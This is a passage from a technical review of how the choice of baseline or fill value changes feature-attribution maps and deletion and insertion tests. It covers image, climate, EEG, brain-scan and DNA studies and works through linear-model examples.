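Shrikumar and colleagues reported in 2017 that DeepLIFT highlighted the outlines of objects in small CIFAR-10 photographs when the reference was a blurred copy of the image. With an all-zero reference, it highlighted background pixels that were hard to interpret. The outlines may come more from the blur than from the network, since a blurred reference favours outlines in any network.

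Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured such changes on a larger scale with Meaningful Perturbation, Fong and Vedaldi's method of deleting parts of an image by blurring them. The method searches for the smallest area whose blurring would make the class probability collapse. Let $z$ be a blurred copy of the photograph $x$, and let the mask $m$ hold a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel, where 1 replaces the pixel fully with its blurred value. The method then looks for

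$$m^* = \arg\min_m\ \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 + f\big(x \odot (1 - m) + z \odot m\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\lVert m \rVert_1$ adds up the mask's values. The constant $\lambda$ sets the price of a larger mask, and further terms keep the mask smooth. The finished mask serves as the attribution map. Here the blurred copy supplies the fill value, so changing the blur radius changes the baseline.

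The experiment used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that four networks all classified correctly. The networks were ordinary and adversarially trained versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Adversarial training uses images with small alterations designed to mislead a network, so that it learns to ignore such changes. For each photograph, Bansal and colleagues compared the mask at a blur radius of 10 with the masks at 5 and 30.

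One of their measures was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures one small window at a time. For a window with contents $a$ in one map and $b$ in the other,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a, b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is a window's mean, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two windows. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows and equals 1 for identical maps.

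Unlike Spearman correlation, SSIM depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. If every score in a map is doubled, each of the two SSIM factors between the original and the doubled map is about 0.8, so the SSIM is about 0.64. Shared blank areas also inflate SSIM, because two blank windows have an SSIM of 1. If 70% of the windows are blank in both maps and the rest have an SSIM of 0.1, the overall SSIM is 0.73.

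As the blur radius grew, the masks for the ordinary ResNet became sparser and more scattered, while those for the adversarially trained ResNet became smoother and more concentrated. This may be because strongly blurring a few scattered patches removes enough evidence to change an ordinary network's output, whereas adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes. The paper plots the agreement scores for blur but does not give their values. By SSIM and Spearman correlation, the ordinary networks' masks varied more than those of the adversarially trained networks. A third measure, which compares the directions of local edges, did not show the same gap.

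Some of this variation may come from the search rather than the blur. For one photograph of a studio couch, the ordinary ResNet's mask was noisy at steps 289 and 319 but stable at steps 209 and 379, and the default is to stop at step 300. The adversarially trained network settled within about 10 steps. An ordinary network's mask can also change considerably when the baseline stays the same. When Bansal and colleagues kept the blur radius fixed and started the search from different random masks, the SSIM between the resulting masks averaged 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary networks and about 0.95 for the adversarially trained ones.

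The blur radius still has its own effect. The researchers gave each mask an insertion score, which tracks how quickly the output recovers as the highest-ranked pixels are returned to an empty image. They averaged this score over the dataset for each setting, which cancels most of the random variation between searches. Changing the blur radius moved the average 16.6 times as much as changing the random seed did, and changing the number of search steps moved it 74 times as much as changing the seed. A user who compares two blur radii therefore also has to check that both searches have finished.

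Their appendix on IG describes a different problem, which can arise when IG maps are averaged over several trials, each with its own baseline. With more trials, the ordinary ResNet's averaged map came to resemble the gradient-times-input map of a different network, the adversarially trained ResNet. The smoother map could therefore mislead a reader about how the ordinary network behaves.

### Patch size and fill colour in occlusion

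The same study also varied the size of the occlusion square, but not its fill colour. It compared maps made with squares of 5, 17, 41 and 53 pixels against maps made with a 29-pixel square, and the average SSIM was 0.62 for GoogLeNet and 0.82 for ResNet. The adversarially trained versions scored 0.65 and 0.69, so adversarial training did not stabilise occlusion maps as it had the learned masks. Changing the size of a 53-pixel square by one pixel gave scores between 0.92 and 0.99.

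These numbers measure the effect of covering larger or smaller regions. For example, when the researchers placed a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on an empty background, squares of up to 29 pixels gave blank maps because enough of the ball always remained visible. These results do not show whether white squares would give different maps from grey ones. The counting network of Zhang and colleagues provides clearer evidence on colour, since occlusion failed with black squares but passed with squares of the background colour.

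Fill colour and patch size also interact. In a linear model, changing the fill value by $\delta$ changes a patch's score by $-\delta$ times the sum of the weights under the patch. A 53-pixel square covers 2,809 pixels and a 5-pixel square covers 25. If the average weight is the same under both, the same colour change shifts the larger square's score about 112 times as much. A finding that fill colour hardly matters for small patches therefore does not carry over to large ones.

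### Baselines inside the network

In De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, the baseline made much less difference. Their method estimates how much a concept, such as "striped", contributes to a class, such as "zebra". It works in four steps:

1. Find the direction in a hidden layer's activations that leads from random images to example images of the concept.
2. Apply IG to the layer's activations instead of the pixels, with all activations at zero as the baseline.
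3. Keep the positive scores and rescale them.
4. Weight them by how well each channel matches the concept and by where the concept appears in the image, then add them up.

The result is a single number per image, on a scale from 0 to 1. To test the baseline, De Santis and colleagues replaced the zeros with the layer's mean activations over random images, and then with Gaussian noise of a similar size centred on that mean. They used 200 images for each of five pairs of concept and class, in seven layers of three networks. The table compares the results with those from the zero baseline:

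| Network | Mean baseline: average change | Mean baseline: Spearman | Noise baseline: average change | Noise baseline: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.016 | 0.980 | 0.027 | 0.969 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.017 | 0.988 | 0.009 | 0.980 |
| VGG16 | 0.009 | 0.987 | 0.023 | 0.977 |

The average change in concept scores grew with layer depth, from 0.005 to 0.027 for the mean baseline and from 0.008 to 0.047 for the noise baseline, partly because the scores are larger in later layers. Numerical error cannot explain these changes, because cutting the integration steps from 300 to 20 changed the scores by 0.002 or less on average.

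De Santis and colleagues ranked images by their concept score, whereas the examples of reversals described earlier ranked the features within one image, so these correlations are not strong evidence against them. In a linear model, a new baseline shifts a feature's score by the same amount in every image. Any fixed weighted sum of the scores therefore also shifts by the same amount in every image, and the ranking of the images does not change.

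The three-feature model with weights (5, 1, 2) shows both effects. Changing the baseline from black to mid-grey lowers the score of $x_1$ by 2.5 in every image. The score goes from 0.5 to −2.0 in an image with $x_1 = 0.1$ and from 1.5 to −1.0 in an image with $x_1 = 0.3$, so $x_1$ still scores higher in the second image. But the ranking of the three features by magnitude reverses completely within the image used earlier, (0.1, 0.9, 0.5).

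This argument applies most directly near the end of a network. If a network only averages its last feature maps over all positions and then takes a weighted sum, the class score is a linear function of those maps. The clipping and rescaling in Visual-TCAV make the result inexact. Fresh noise for each image also shifts each score by a different amount, which is consistent with the slightly lower correlations for the noise baseline. The weights in the fourth step do not depend on the IG baseline either, so all three versions of a concept score share them, which raises their agreement.

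Zero may also be a more natural baseline for hidden layers than for input pixels. A hidden unit that computes $\max(0, z)$ outputs zero when it has not detected its pattern, so zero activation represents an absent feature better than a black pixel does, since a black pixel is an observation like any other.

A network can choose a class because a pattern is absent. De Santis and colleagues trained a network on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, each tagged with the letter C, T or Z. The network learned to answer "zebra" whenever it found neither a C nor a T. A unit that detects the T is inactive in such a picture, so with a zero baseline it must get a score of zero, even though its inactivity helped produce the answer. With the mean activation as the baseline, the unit could get a nonzero score, because it would normally be active in some pictures.

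### Four baselines for one climate map

In climate science, the user can often say exactly what each baseline means. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, used 80 simulations of the same climate from 1850 to 2100. The simulations have the same greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and other outside influences, but each has its own year-to-year fluctuations. Averaging all 80 removes most of the fluctuations and leaves the warming caused by the outside influences.

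The researchers trained a small network to predict this averaged global temperature from one simulation's temperature map for the same year. The input had 10,512 grid points, and the network had two hidden layers, of eight and five units. On ten simulations held back from training, its predictions were off by 0.068 °C on average. For the 2022 map of one simulation, it predicted 15.4 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues then explained that prediction with four baselines:

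| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with the largest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero at every point | About 0 °C | 15.4 °C | From 55°S to 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

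Each map explains a different temperature difference. The second row shows which regions made 2022 warmer than the nineteenth century, and the first row would mislead someone looking for that. The Himalayas are among the strongest contributors only in the second row, while many places in the deep tropics stand out only in the first.

Because this network is nearly linear, its map for a zero baseline is approximately the sum of two maps. One compares 2022 with 1850–1880 and totals 1.3 °C, and the other compares 1850–1880 with zero and totals 14.1 °C. About 92% of the zero-baseline total therefore concerns heat already present in 1850–1880.

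Mamalakis and colleagues read the zero-baseline map as a sign that the network has learned why the globe is not at 0 °C, namely the heat stored in the tropics and subtropics. A simpler reading follows from the formula. A tropical grid point differs from 0 °C by 25 degrees or more, so it gets a large score even if its weight is ordinary. The map also depends on the temperature scale. Zero degrees Fahrenheit is −17.8 °C, so converting the same network's inputs to Fahrenheit would change its zero-baseline map.

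The other baselines give more information about the network, because a difference from the baseline makes an attribution possible but does not guarantee one. The Arctic warmed strongly between 1850–1880 and 2022, so its grid points differ greatly from their baseline values, yet they received almost no attribution. The researchers suggest that high-latitude temperatures vary too much from year to year to be reliable predictors. Similarly, the IG map for 2025 did not highlight the eastern tropical Pacific, although the input map contains a strong pattern there from the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, a natural fluctuation. This is the expected result if the network had learned to ignore such fluctuations.

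The maps for 1850–1880 and 2070–2100 highlight many of the same regions, but with mostly opposite signs, because 2022 is warmer than the first period and cooler than the second. Comparing their absolute values could make them look very similar.

All these changes come from the baseline rather than the attribution method, since IG and DeepSHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that the two methods would seem to disagree if they were compared using different baselines. They probably agree partly because the network is small and the task is nearly linear, so the agreement may be weaker in larger models.

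### Average states that never occur

An average is a convenient baseline for weather and climate, but it can describe a state that never occurs. The 1850–1880 average is a mild case of this, because it smooths out year-to-year fluctuations and so doesn't quite match any single year.

The Lorenz-63 system is a more extreme case. It is a simplified model of convection with three variables, and researchers often use it to study chaos. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast it 0.25 time units ahead. The equations are

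$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

A trajectory circles one of two points, near $x = y = 8.5$ and $x = y = -8.5$, and switches between them at irregular times. Reversing the signs of $x$ and $y$ leaves the equations unchanged, so over a long run the trajectory spends about equal time around each point and the averages of $x$ and $y$ approach zero.

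A user who takes this long-run average as the baseline is using a state that a chaotic trajectory never visits. The average lies on the line where $x$ and $y$ are both zero. On that line, their rates of change are also zero, so they stay at zero while $z$ shrinks towards zero. Two trajectories of such a system can't meet, so a trajectory that starts elsewhere never reaches the line.

A user could choose this baseline without noticing, because Higgs and colleagues standardised their data by subtracting the mean, which makes an all-zero input the average state. Their network explained 99.99% of the variation in its test data, but those data came from a chaotic trajectory, so the figure does not measure how well the network forecasts from the average state. By completeness, any error in the output at the baseline enters the total of every map that uses it. That output can be checked against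 the true system, in which $z$ should fall to about 51% of its starting value in 0.25 time units while $x$ and $y$ stay at zero.

The known equations also help to distinguish errors from differences caused by the choice of baseline. Higgs and colleagues calculated reference attributions from the physics alone and matched them to methods with and without a user-chosen baseline. If the network's attributions differ from the physical ones when both are calculated with the same baseline, the choice of baseline cannot explain the difference. The team found that the network's attributions could differ most from the physical ones where its forecasts were most accurate. Those attributions may still be faithful to the network, which may have learned a different way to forecast accurately.

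### Zero and noise baselines for brain signals

The baseline made little difference in a study of electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, trained networks to distinguish 70 people with depression from 70 healthy people. The networks classified 91% of participants correctly. Each input was a two-second segment with 400 measurements from each of 19 electrodes.

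To test the baseline's effect, they applied IG to 4,000 segments from patients the networks had identified correctly. They compared an all-zero baseline with Gaussian noise that had the mean and variance of the training data. For each baseline, they averaged the absolute attributions over time and then over each patient's segments, and used the results to rank the 19 electrodes. The 4,000 segments came from at most 70 patients, so they are far from independent.

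Šarčević and Frid compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of electrode pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order. For the highest-ranked electrodes, they also used the Jaccard index, which is the number of electrodes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They describe the tau values as consistently high across the five divisions of the data, but plot them without printing the numbers. Their results section says the comparison is between a zero baseline and subject-specific baselines, which differs from the description in their methods section, so it is unclear which pair of baselines the plot compares.

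If the methods section is right, we should expect high agreement from the formula. The researchers standardised each channel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the zero baseline sits at the centre of the noise. Suppose a standardised recording also varies like Gaussian noise. Its difference from zero then has a standard deviation of 1, and its difference from the noise baseline has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. In a linear model, switching from the zero baseline to the noise baseline therefore raises every electrode's average absolute score by about 41% and leaves the ranking unchanged. The result is evidence that electrode rankings are stable across two baselines with the same centre, but it provides little evidence about a baseline such as a healthy person's recording.

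The methods in the study also disagree in a way that may come from their baselines. IG and a combination of Grad-CAM with gradient times input had a tau of 0.93, or about 6 reversed pairs out of 171. DeepSHAP's tau with the other methods was only 0.36 to 0.44, or roughly 50 reversed pairs. Šarčević and Frid attribute this to the way DeepSHAP calculates scores, but DeepSHAP also used 40 real training segments as its baselines, while gradient times input implies a zero baseline.

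The warning from Mamalakis and colleagues applies here, since their two methods agreed once they shared a baseline. But permutation importance provides evidence on the other side. It also relies on real recordings, because it replaces a channel with values from other segments, yet its tau with IG was 0.89. Running DeepSHAP with a zero baseline would settle the question.

### Healthy brains and empty scans

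Brain-scan studies use baselines with very different meanings. *Classification and Visualization of Chemotherapy-Induced Cognitive Impairment in Volumetric Convolutional Neural Networks* used an all-zero volume to find the regions that distinguish cancer survivors after chemotherapy from healthy people. *Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification* used the average scan of cognitively normal people. Both choices can be valid, but the resulting maps should not be read in the same way.

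Fluid is dark in the most common type of structural scan, so a place where fluid has replaced shrunken brain tissue might have a brightness of 0.1, compared with 0.55 in the average healthy scan. The difference from an empty volume is only 0.1, while the difference from the healthy average is −0.45, more than four times as large in magnitude. A network that uses tissue loss could therefore have a faint map with the empty baseline and a clear one with the healthy average. These numbers illustrate the formula and do not come from either study.

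Both brain-scan baselines are used in classification tasks, but they lead to different comparisons, as do the opposite-class baselines in some pathology studies. These cases also limit the claim by Mamalakis and colleagues that a classifier needs only one baseline because its classes already define what to compare.

Dolci, Cruciani and colleagues (2023), in *Objective Assessment of the Bias Introduced by Baseline Signals*, compared IG maps from different baselines with those from a reference baseline. They found differences in both data types they studied and concluded that users need to find an "optimal" baseline. The differences confirm that the choice matters in practice, but they are bias only if the user wanted to know how the input differs from the reference baseline.

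A model that combines several kinds of data may use several baselines. *An interpretable generative multimodal neuroimaging-genomics framework for decoding Alzheimer's disease* used zeros for structural scans and for measures of brain activity at rest, but Gaussian noise for genetic variants. Completeness still holds for the three sets of scores together. However, comparing the total for the scans with the total for the genes means comparing a difference from an empty scan with a difference from random numbers, and another draw of the noise could change the relative size of the two totals.

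### Reference sequences for DNA

Absence is harder to define for DNA because every position in a sequence has a letter. Networks usually receive each position as four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. An all-zero baseline therefore has no letter at any position, unlike any real sequence.

For DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues proposed two other references in 2017. One has the expected background frequencies of the four letters at every position. The other is a shuffled copy of the sequence itself, with scores averaged over many shuffles. They obtained sensible results with both.

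The problem with an all-zero baseline is that it can give different scores to two linear models that produce the same output for every real sequence. Suppose the weights at one position are 2 for A, 0 for C, 1 for G and 0 for T, and the position holds an A. The position scores 2. Adding 5 to all four weights and subtracting 5 from the model's constant raises the score to 7, but the output for every real sequence stays the same because each has exactly one letter at this position.

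With background frequencies of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the expected weight in the original model is $0.3 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.8$, and the position's score, added over its four numbers, is $2 - 0.8 = 1.2$. After the change, it is $7 - 5.8 = 1.2$ again. In general, if the frequencies $p_b$ add up to 1, the score for letter $a$ is

$$w_a - \sum_b p_b w_b$$

and a constant added to all four weights cancels. The all-zero map depends on a quantity that no experiment with real sequences could detect, so here the changed map is better described as an error than as the answer to another question.

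The choice between background frequencies and shuffled sequences can also change the total attribution. For example, suppose a model counts the letters G and C in a sequence of 200 letters, 140 of which are G or C. If G and C have a combined background frequency of 40%, the background reference has an expected count of 80, so the attributions must add up to 60. A shuffled copy still contains 140, so with that as the reference the attributions add up to zero. Averaged over many shuffles, each G or C scores 0.3 and each A or T scores −0.7.

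Both results are correct. The background reference includes the sequence's overall composition in the explanation, while shuffling removes it and leaves only what depends on the order of the letters. A biologist looking for a short pattern to which a protein binds may prefer shuffling, but it would hide the evidence if the network were relying on composition as a shortcut.

Shuffled references are also more realistic than the background reference. Every shuffled copy is a valid sequence, but no sequence has a position that is 30% A and 20% C, so a network's output for the background reference is an extrapolation. DeepLIFT benefits fully from shuffled references because it evaluates the network only on the input and the reference, while IG also uses mixtures of the two, which are not valid sequences.

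## Tests that remove the top-ranked features

To choose between background frequencies and shuffled sequences as a baseline, a biologist could replace the letters that each baseline's map ranks highest and see which replacements lower the network's output more. Removal tests like this can be run on any trained network. They don't require a known correct map, so researchers often use them to compare attribution methods, and some have used them to compare baselines.

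Like occlusion, these tests need a fill value, and choosing one raises the same problem as choosing a baseline.

### Deletion, insertion and top-k tests

A deletion test starts from the intact input and replaces features one after another, from the highest attribution to the lowest. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) calls this test pixel-flipping and treats a smaller area under the curve of outputs as a sign of a better explanation. Let $S_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked features out of $d$, and let $v$ be the fill value. Apart from scaling, the area is

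$$\mathrm{Del} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} f\big(x_{S_k \leftarrow v}\big)$$

An insertion test starts from an input made entirely of fill values and restores the original features in the same order. A larger area is better here, because restoring the most important features first should bring the output back quickly.

A top-k test replaces only the $k$ highest-ranked features, or the highest-ranked $k$ percent, and records how far the output falls. Repeating it for several values of $k$ traces the early part of the deletion curve. If the probability of "goldfinch" falls from 0.95 to 0.60 when the top 10% of pixels are replaced, the curve passes through 0.60 at the 10% mark.

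The earlier linear model, with weights (5, 1, 2) and input (0.1, 0.9, 0.5), outputs 2.4. With a black baseline, its features rank $x_3, x_2, x_1$. Replacing them with black in that order lowers the output to 1.4, then 0.5, then 0, so the deletion area is 1.9. Restoring them in the same order raises the output from 0 to 1.0, then 1.9, then 2.4, so the insertion area is 5.3.

### Two fills and a thousand photographs

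*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* applied top-k tests to its alternative baselines in 2020, using 1,000 photographs that the network classified correctly. The tests replaced the top-ranked pixels with either a mean value or blurred versions of those pixels. A random ranking served as a control.

Training samples and uniform noise did better than most other baselines with both fills. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, an especially strong result that the article noted. The baseline and the fill used the same blur width, 20.

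A pixel's value can largely be predicted from its neighbours, so a second test replaced a whole box of pixels around the centre of mass of each attribution map. All the baselines performed about equally, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. The article suggests that this is because the main object in a photograph is usually in the middle, which is also where the centre of mass of random noise falls. The box test therefore provides very little evidence about which baseline is best.

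The article lists several reasons for caution about its ranking. Every method used 500 samples, although a constant baseline needs fewer samples to converge than an average over many baselines. The tests covered only one blur width and one level of Gaussian noise. The article also leaves others to test whether uniform baselines would do even better if the removed pixels were replaced with uniform noise.

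### Tabular data and the conflict over uniform noise

In 2021 Haug and colleagues ran top-k tests on five tabular datasets covering body movements, card fraud, crime rates, spam and reoffending. They tested IG, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP, which estimates a feature's average effect across many subsets of the other features. The first three methods explained a network with one hidden layer, and KernelSHAP explained a support vector machine classifier. The researchers kept the network shallow because deeper ones tend to dampen noise in their inputs.

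One study replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and measured how far the F1 score of the classifier's predictions fell. No baseline was best in every case. Constant, blurred, Gaussian and training-sample baselines usually did well. Uniform and maximum-distance baselines often failed to beat a control called the "random baseline", which was presumably a random ranking of the features.

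The poor result for uniform noise contradicts the *Distill* article. Haug and colleagues suspect that the cause is the unrealistic values that uniform draws can produce in tabular data. The linear model shows how these values could distort a ranking. Suppose two columns have equal weights and a standard deviation of 1. One ranges from −2 to 2, while the other, a column of payments with a few enormous values, ranges from −0.5 to 40. A typical row has values near 0 in both columns.

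With a uniform baseline, the typical score size is 1 for the first column and about 20 for the second, and the second column ranks higher in about 96% of draws. Yet replacing either column with noise of standard deviation 1 would disturb the output equally. Standardising the data, as the researchers did, equalises the columns' spread but not their ranges. The maximum-distance baseline has the same problem because it moves the second column to 40.

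Pixels don't have this problem because they all share one range and use most of it. Uniform noise can therefore be a reasonable baseline for photographs and a poor one for payments, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

The good result for Gaussian noise is more surprising, because averaging signed scores over noise centred on the input cancels the linear part of a map. One possible explanation is that the test ranked features by magnitude using only a few draws. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, a single draw $\varepsilon_i$ gives a score of size $|w_i|\,|\varepsilon_i|$, so features with large weights tend to rank high. Replacing those features with noise also changes the model's output most.

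The constant and blurred baselines gave almost identical results, as expected if the blur was strong. If the constant was zero, it was also the mean of every standardised column, which would help explain why training samples did about as well. The study therefore compared fewer distinct baselines than it listed.

### Three path methods with three baselines

A test from 2026 shows how much a baseline can change a score even when the network, photographs and attribution method stay the same. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, compared plain IG with two variants, Guided IG and their own Spectral IG, that replace its straight line with other paths. They used 500 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet18, and scored each map by its insertion area minus its deletion area, so higher is better:

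| Baseline | Plain IG | Guided IG | Spectral IG | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 | Spectral, Guided, Plain |
| Mean colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 | Guided, Spectral, Plain |
| Blurred copy | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 | Spectral, Plain, Guided |

The three methods rank in a different order in every row. Replacing the zero baseline with a blurred copy raises plain IG's score by 0.147, which is more than three-quarters of the 0.189 gained by keeping the zero baseline and switching to Spectral IG.

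Kim and colleagues conclude that Spectral IG is robust to the baseline, because its scores vary by only 0.032, compared with 0.147 for plain IG. However, two maps can get similar scores even if they rank very different pixels first, because removing either set of pixels can lower the output by the same amount.

The table also gives reason to doubt some comparisons between methods. In the paper's main ImageNet comparison on ResNet18, plain IG with a zero baseline scored 0.159, while Blur IG, which starts from a blurred photograph and gradually sharpens it, scored 0.312. Plain IG with a blurred baseline scored 0.304, almost as high as Blur IG. Blur IG's advantage may therefore come mostly from its starting image rather than its path. This is only a rough estimate, because the two comparisons may differ in their photographs and blur widths.

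Kim and colleagues do not state what replaced the removed pixels in the test, which makes the gain from blurring hard to interpret. If the test also used blurred pixels as replacements, the blurred baseline had an advantage unrelated to how well it explains the network.

### Why a fill value confirms its own baseline

The advantage is easy to prove for a linear model. Replacing feature $i$ with the fill value $v_i$ lowers the output by

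$$s_i = w_i(x_i - v_i)$$

This is also the score that IG, DeepLIFT and occlusion give the feature when the baseline is $v$. If a map ranks the features in the order $i_1, i_2, \dots, i_d$, the deletion area is

$$\mathrm{Del} = d\,f(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{d} (d - j + 1)\, s_{i_j}$$

Each feature's drop lowers the curve from its removal onward, so the drop from the first feature removed counts $d$ times in the area and the drop from the last counts once. Whatever the weights, the area is therefore smallest when the features with the largest $s_i$ are removed first. The map whose baseline equals the fill value ranks them in this order, so no other map can give a smaller area.

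For the three-feature model, signed scores rank the features $x_3, x_2, x_1$ with a black baseline and $x_2, x_3, x_1$ with a mid-grey or white one. Their deletion areas are as follows, with the lower and better value in bold:

| Fill value | Map with black baseline | Map with mid-grey or white baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Black | **1.9** | 2.0 |
| Mid-grey | 8.4 | **8.0** |
| White | 14.9 | **14.0** |

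A researcher comparing black and grey baselines would conclude that the better one is whichever colour they used to replace the removed pixels. This result reflects only the choice of fill value, since all the maps are exact and the network is the same throughout.

The ranking has to use signed scores. Ranked by magnitude, $x_1$ comes first in the mid-grey map because its score is −2.0. Replacing $x_1$ with grey raises the output, and the deletion area becomes 12.4, worse than the black map's 8.4 even though the mid-grey baseline matches the fill. A paper that reports a removal test should therefore state whether the ranking used absolute values.

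The same circularity occurs in the earlier contrast model, $\max(0, u - v)$, with a white patch beside a black one. The black-baseline map credits only the white patch. A test with a black fill supports this map because painting the white patch black lowers the output from 1 to 0, while painting the black patch black changes nothing. A test with a white fill equally supports the white-baseline map, which credits only the black patch. Each test supports a map that omits one patch, although the output depends on both.

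A test that replaces removed pixels with the baseline color cannot reveal baseline blindness, the failure to give attribution to pixels that match the baseline. A killer whale's black skin could be essential to the network, but a map made with a black baseline gives it no attribution. Overwriting the skin with black doesn't change the image, so the test would also show no contribution.

Part of the result holds for occlusion in any deterministic network. If occlusion and the deletion test both replace one feature at a time with the same fill, occlusion has already measured the output after every possible first removal, so removing its top-ranked feature gives the lowest output possible after one removal. This may not hold for later removals, because the features may interact.

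The circularity may also explain part of the result in the *Distill* article. Its two best-performing baselines were training samples and uniform noise. In a linear model, these are equivalent to the training mean and mid-grey, which are often close for photographs. If the mean fill was the training mean, the training-sample baseline matched it and the noise baseline came close. The blurred baseline matched the blurred fill exactly. But training samples and uniform noise also did well with the blurred fill, which neither resembles, and this is better evidence for them than their success with the mean fill.

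Maps may also score better when they explain the same output that the test measures. Kim and colleagues computed their maps for the class probability, and their tests measured the network's confidence. When they computed Spectral IG maps for the logit instead, the insertion-minus-deletion score fell in all nine combinations of dataset and network, by 0.129 on average. They attribute the fall to unstable gradients of the logit. The score may also have fallen because the test did not measure the logit.

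### Rankings of methods under eleven fills

The choice of fill can also change which attribution method appears to be best. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (2020) introduced a method called ABELE and tested whether classifications stayed the same when it masked the pixels marked as unimportant in a map. With a white or grey mask, ABELE was among the best methods. With a black mask, it was about average on a fashion dataset and poor on MNIST, where most of the background is already black.

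Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) studied this effect on a larger scale in *Back to the Baseline*. They ran deletion tests on a ResNet50 with more than 15 attribution methods, over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 fills, including constant colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and images with part of their frequency content scrambled. The ranking of the methods changed greatly from one fill to another, so a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing the fill. The paper is dated June 2024 but came out in December 2025.

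Insertion rankings were much steadier than deletion rankings. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, deletion was just as unreliable as on the ResNet50, and insertion depended more on the fill.

Picard and colleagues also give two propositions about linear models to show that the problem does not come from the complexity of deep networks. The first is that, when removed features are set to zero, gradient times input, IG, occlusion and RISE, a method that averages outputs over random masks, all minimise the deletion area. With a zero baseline for IG, this follows from the formula above, since all four methods rank features by $w_i x_i$. The published proof drops a minus sign, so the expression it minimises would be smallest if the largest contributions were removed last, but its conclusion that they should be removed first is correct.

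The second proposition has a sign error that affects its conclusion. It concerns a fill that adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to a feature's value, and it states that the deletion area is smallest when the features with the largest weights go first. Plain gradients produce this order, as does the version of SmoothGrad that averages gradients without multiplying them by the image. However, noise of this kind raises a feature by 0.5 on average, so replacing feature $i$ raises the output by $w_i/2$. The expected area is

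$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Del}] = d\,f(x) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(d - j + 1)\,w_{i_j}$$

and it is smallest when the features with the smallest weights go first. For weights of (5, 1, 2), removing the largest weight first gives an expected area of 17.2, the worst possible result. Removing the smallest first gives 13.2.

Correcting the sign doesn't change the main argument. With a zero fill, the best order depends on $w_i x_i$, and with added noise it depends on the weights alone, so no single ranking is best under both fills for every input. But the second proposition doesn't describe the uniform fill in the experiments, which replaces a pixel with noise instead of adding noise to it. The replacement values average 0.5, so in a linear model the best ranking on average is the one a mid-grey baseline gives.

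The paper also states that the same order is optimal for both insertion and deletion. This is true in a linear model, where restoring a feature adds exactly what removing it subtracts. By that reasoning, insertion rankings should vary with the fill as much as deletion rankings do, but they stayed steady in the experiments, which this reasoning does not explain.

### Images unlike anything in the training data

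Picard and colleagues attribute this to the images from which insertion starts. An image of pure noise or grey is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data, so training does little to constrain the network's response to it. To measure how far each test image was from the training data, they compared the network's internal representation of it with that of the closest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, compared with 20% of the score for deletion, which starts from an intact photograph.

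Insertion may therefore mainly measure how quickly a map's top pixels turn a strange image back into one the network can process. The ranking of methods could stay the same under many fills because the methods differ in this ability, rather than because the ranking reflects what the network uses in the original photograph, so a stable ranking could still be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues were able to check correctness, because they had set the weights of their colour-counting network by hand. They ranked attribution methods by how well the maps matched the known answer, then ranked them again with removal tests. They used insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N, which changes $N$ randomly chosen pixels and compares the change in output with the sum of their attributions. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each test's ranking and the correct one:

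| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts erratically to unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

When the network reacted erratically to unfamiliar colours, the insertion test's ranking of methods was almost uncorrelated with the correct ranking. All three tests improved when the network ignored these colours, so unfamiliar inputs caused part of the error. They affected the insertion test most, which is consistent with the finding from trained networks that it relies heavily on such inputs. Each ranking covers only a few methods, so the individual correlations are imprecise.

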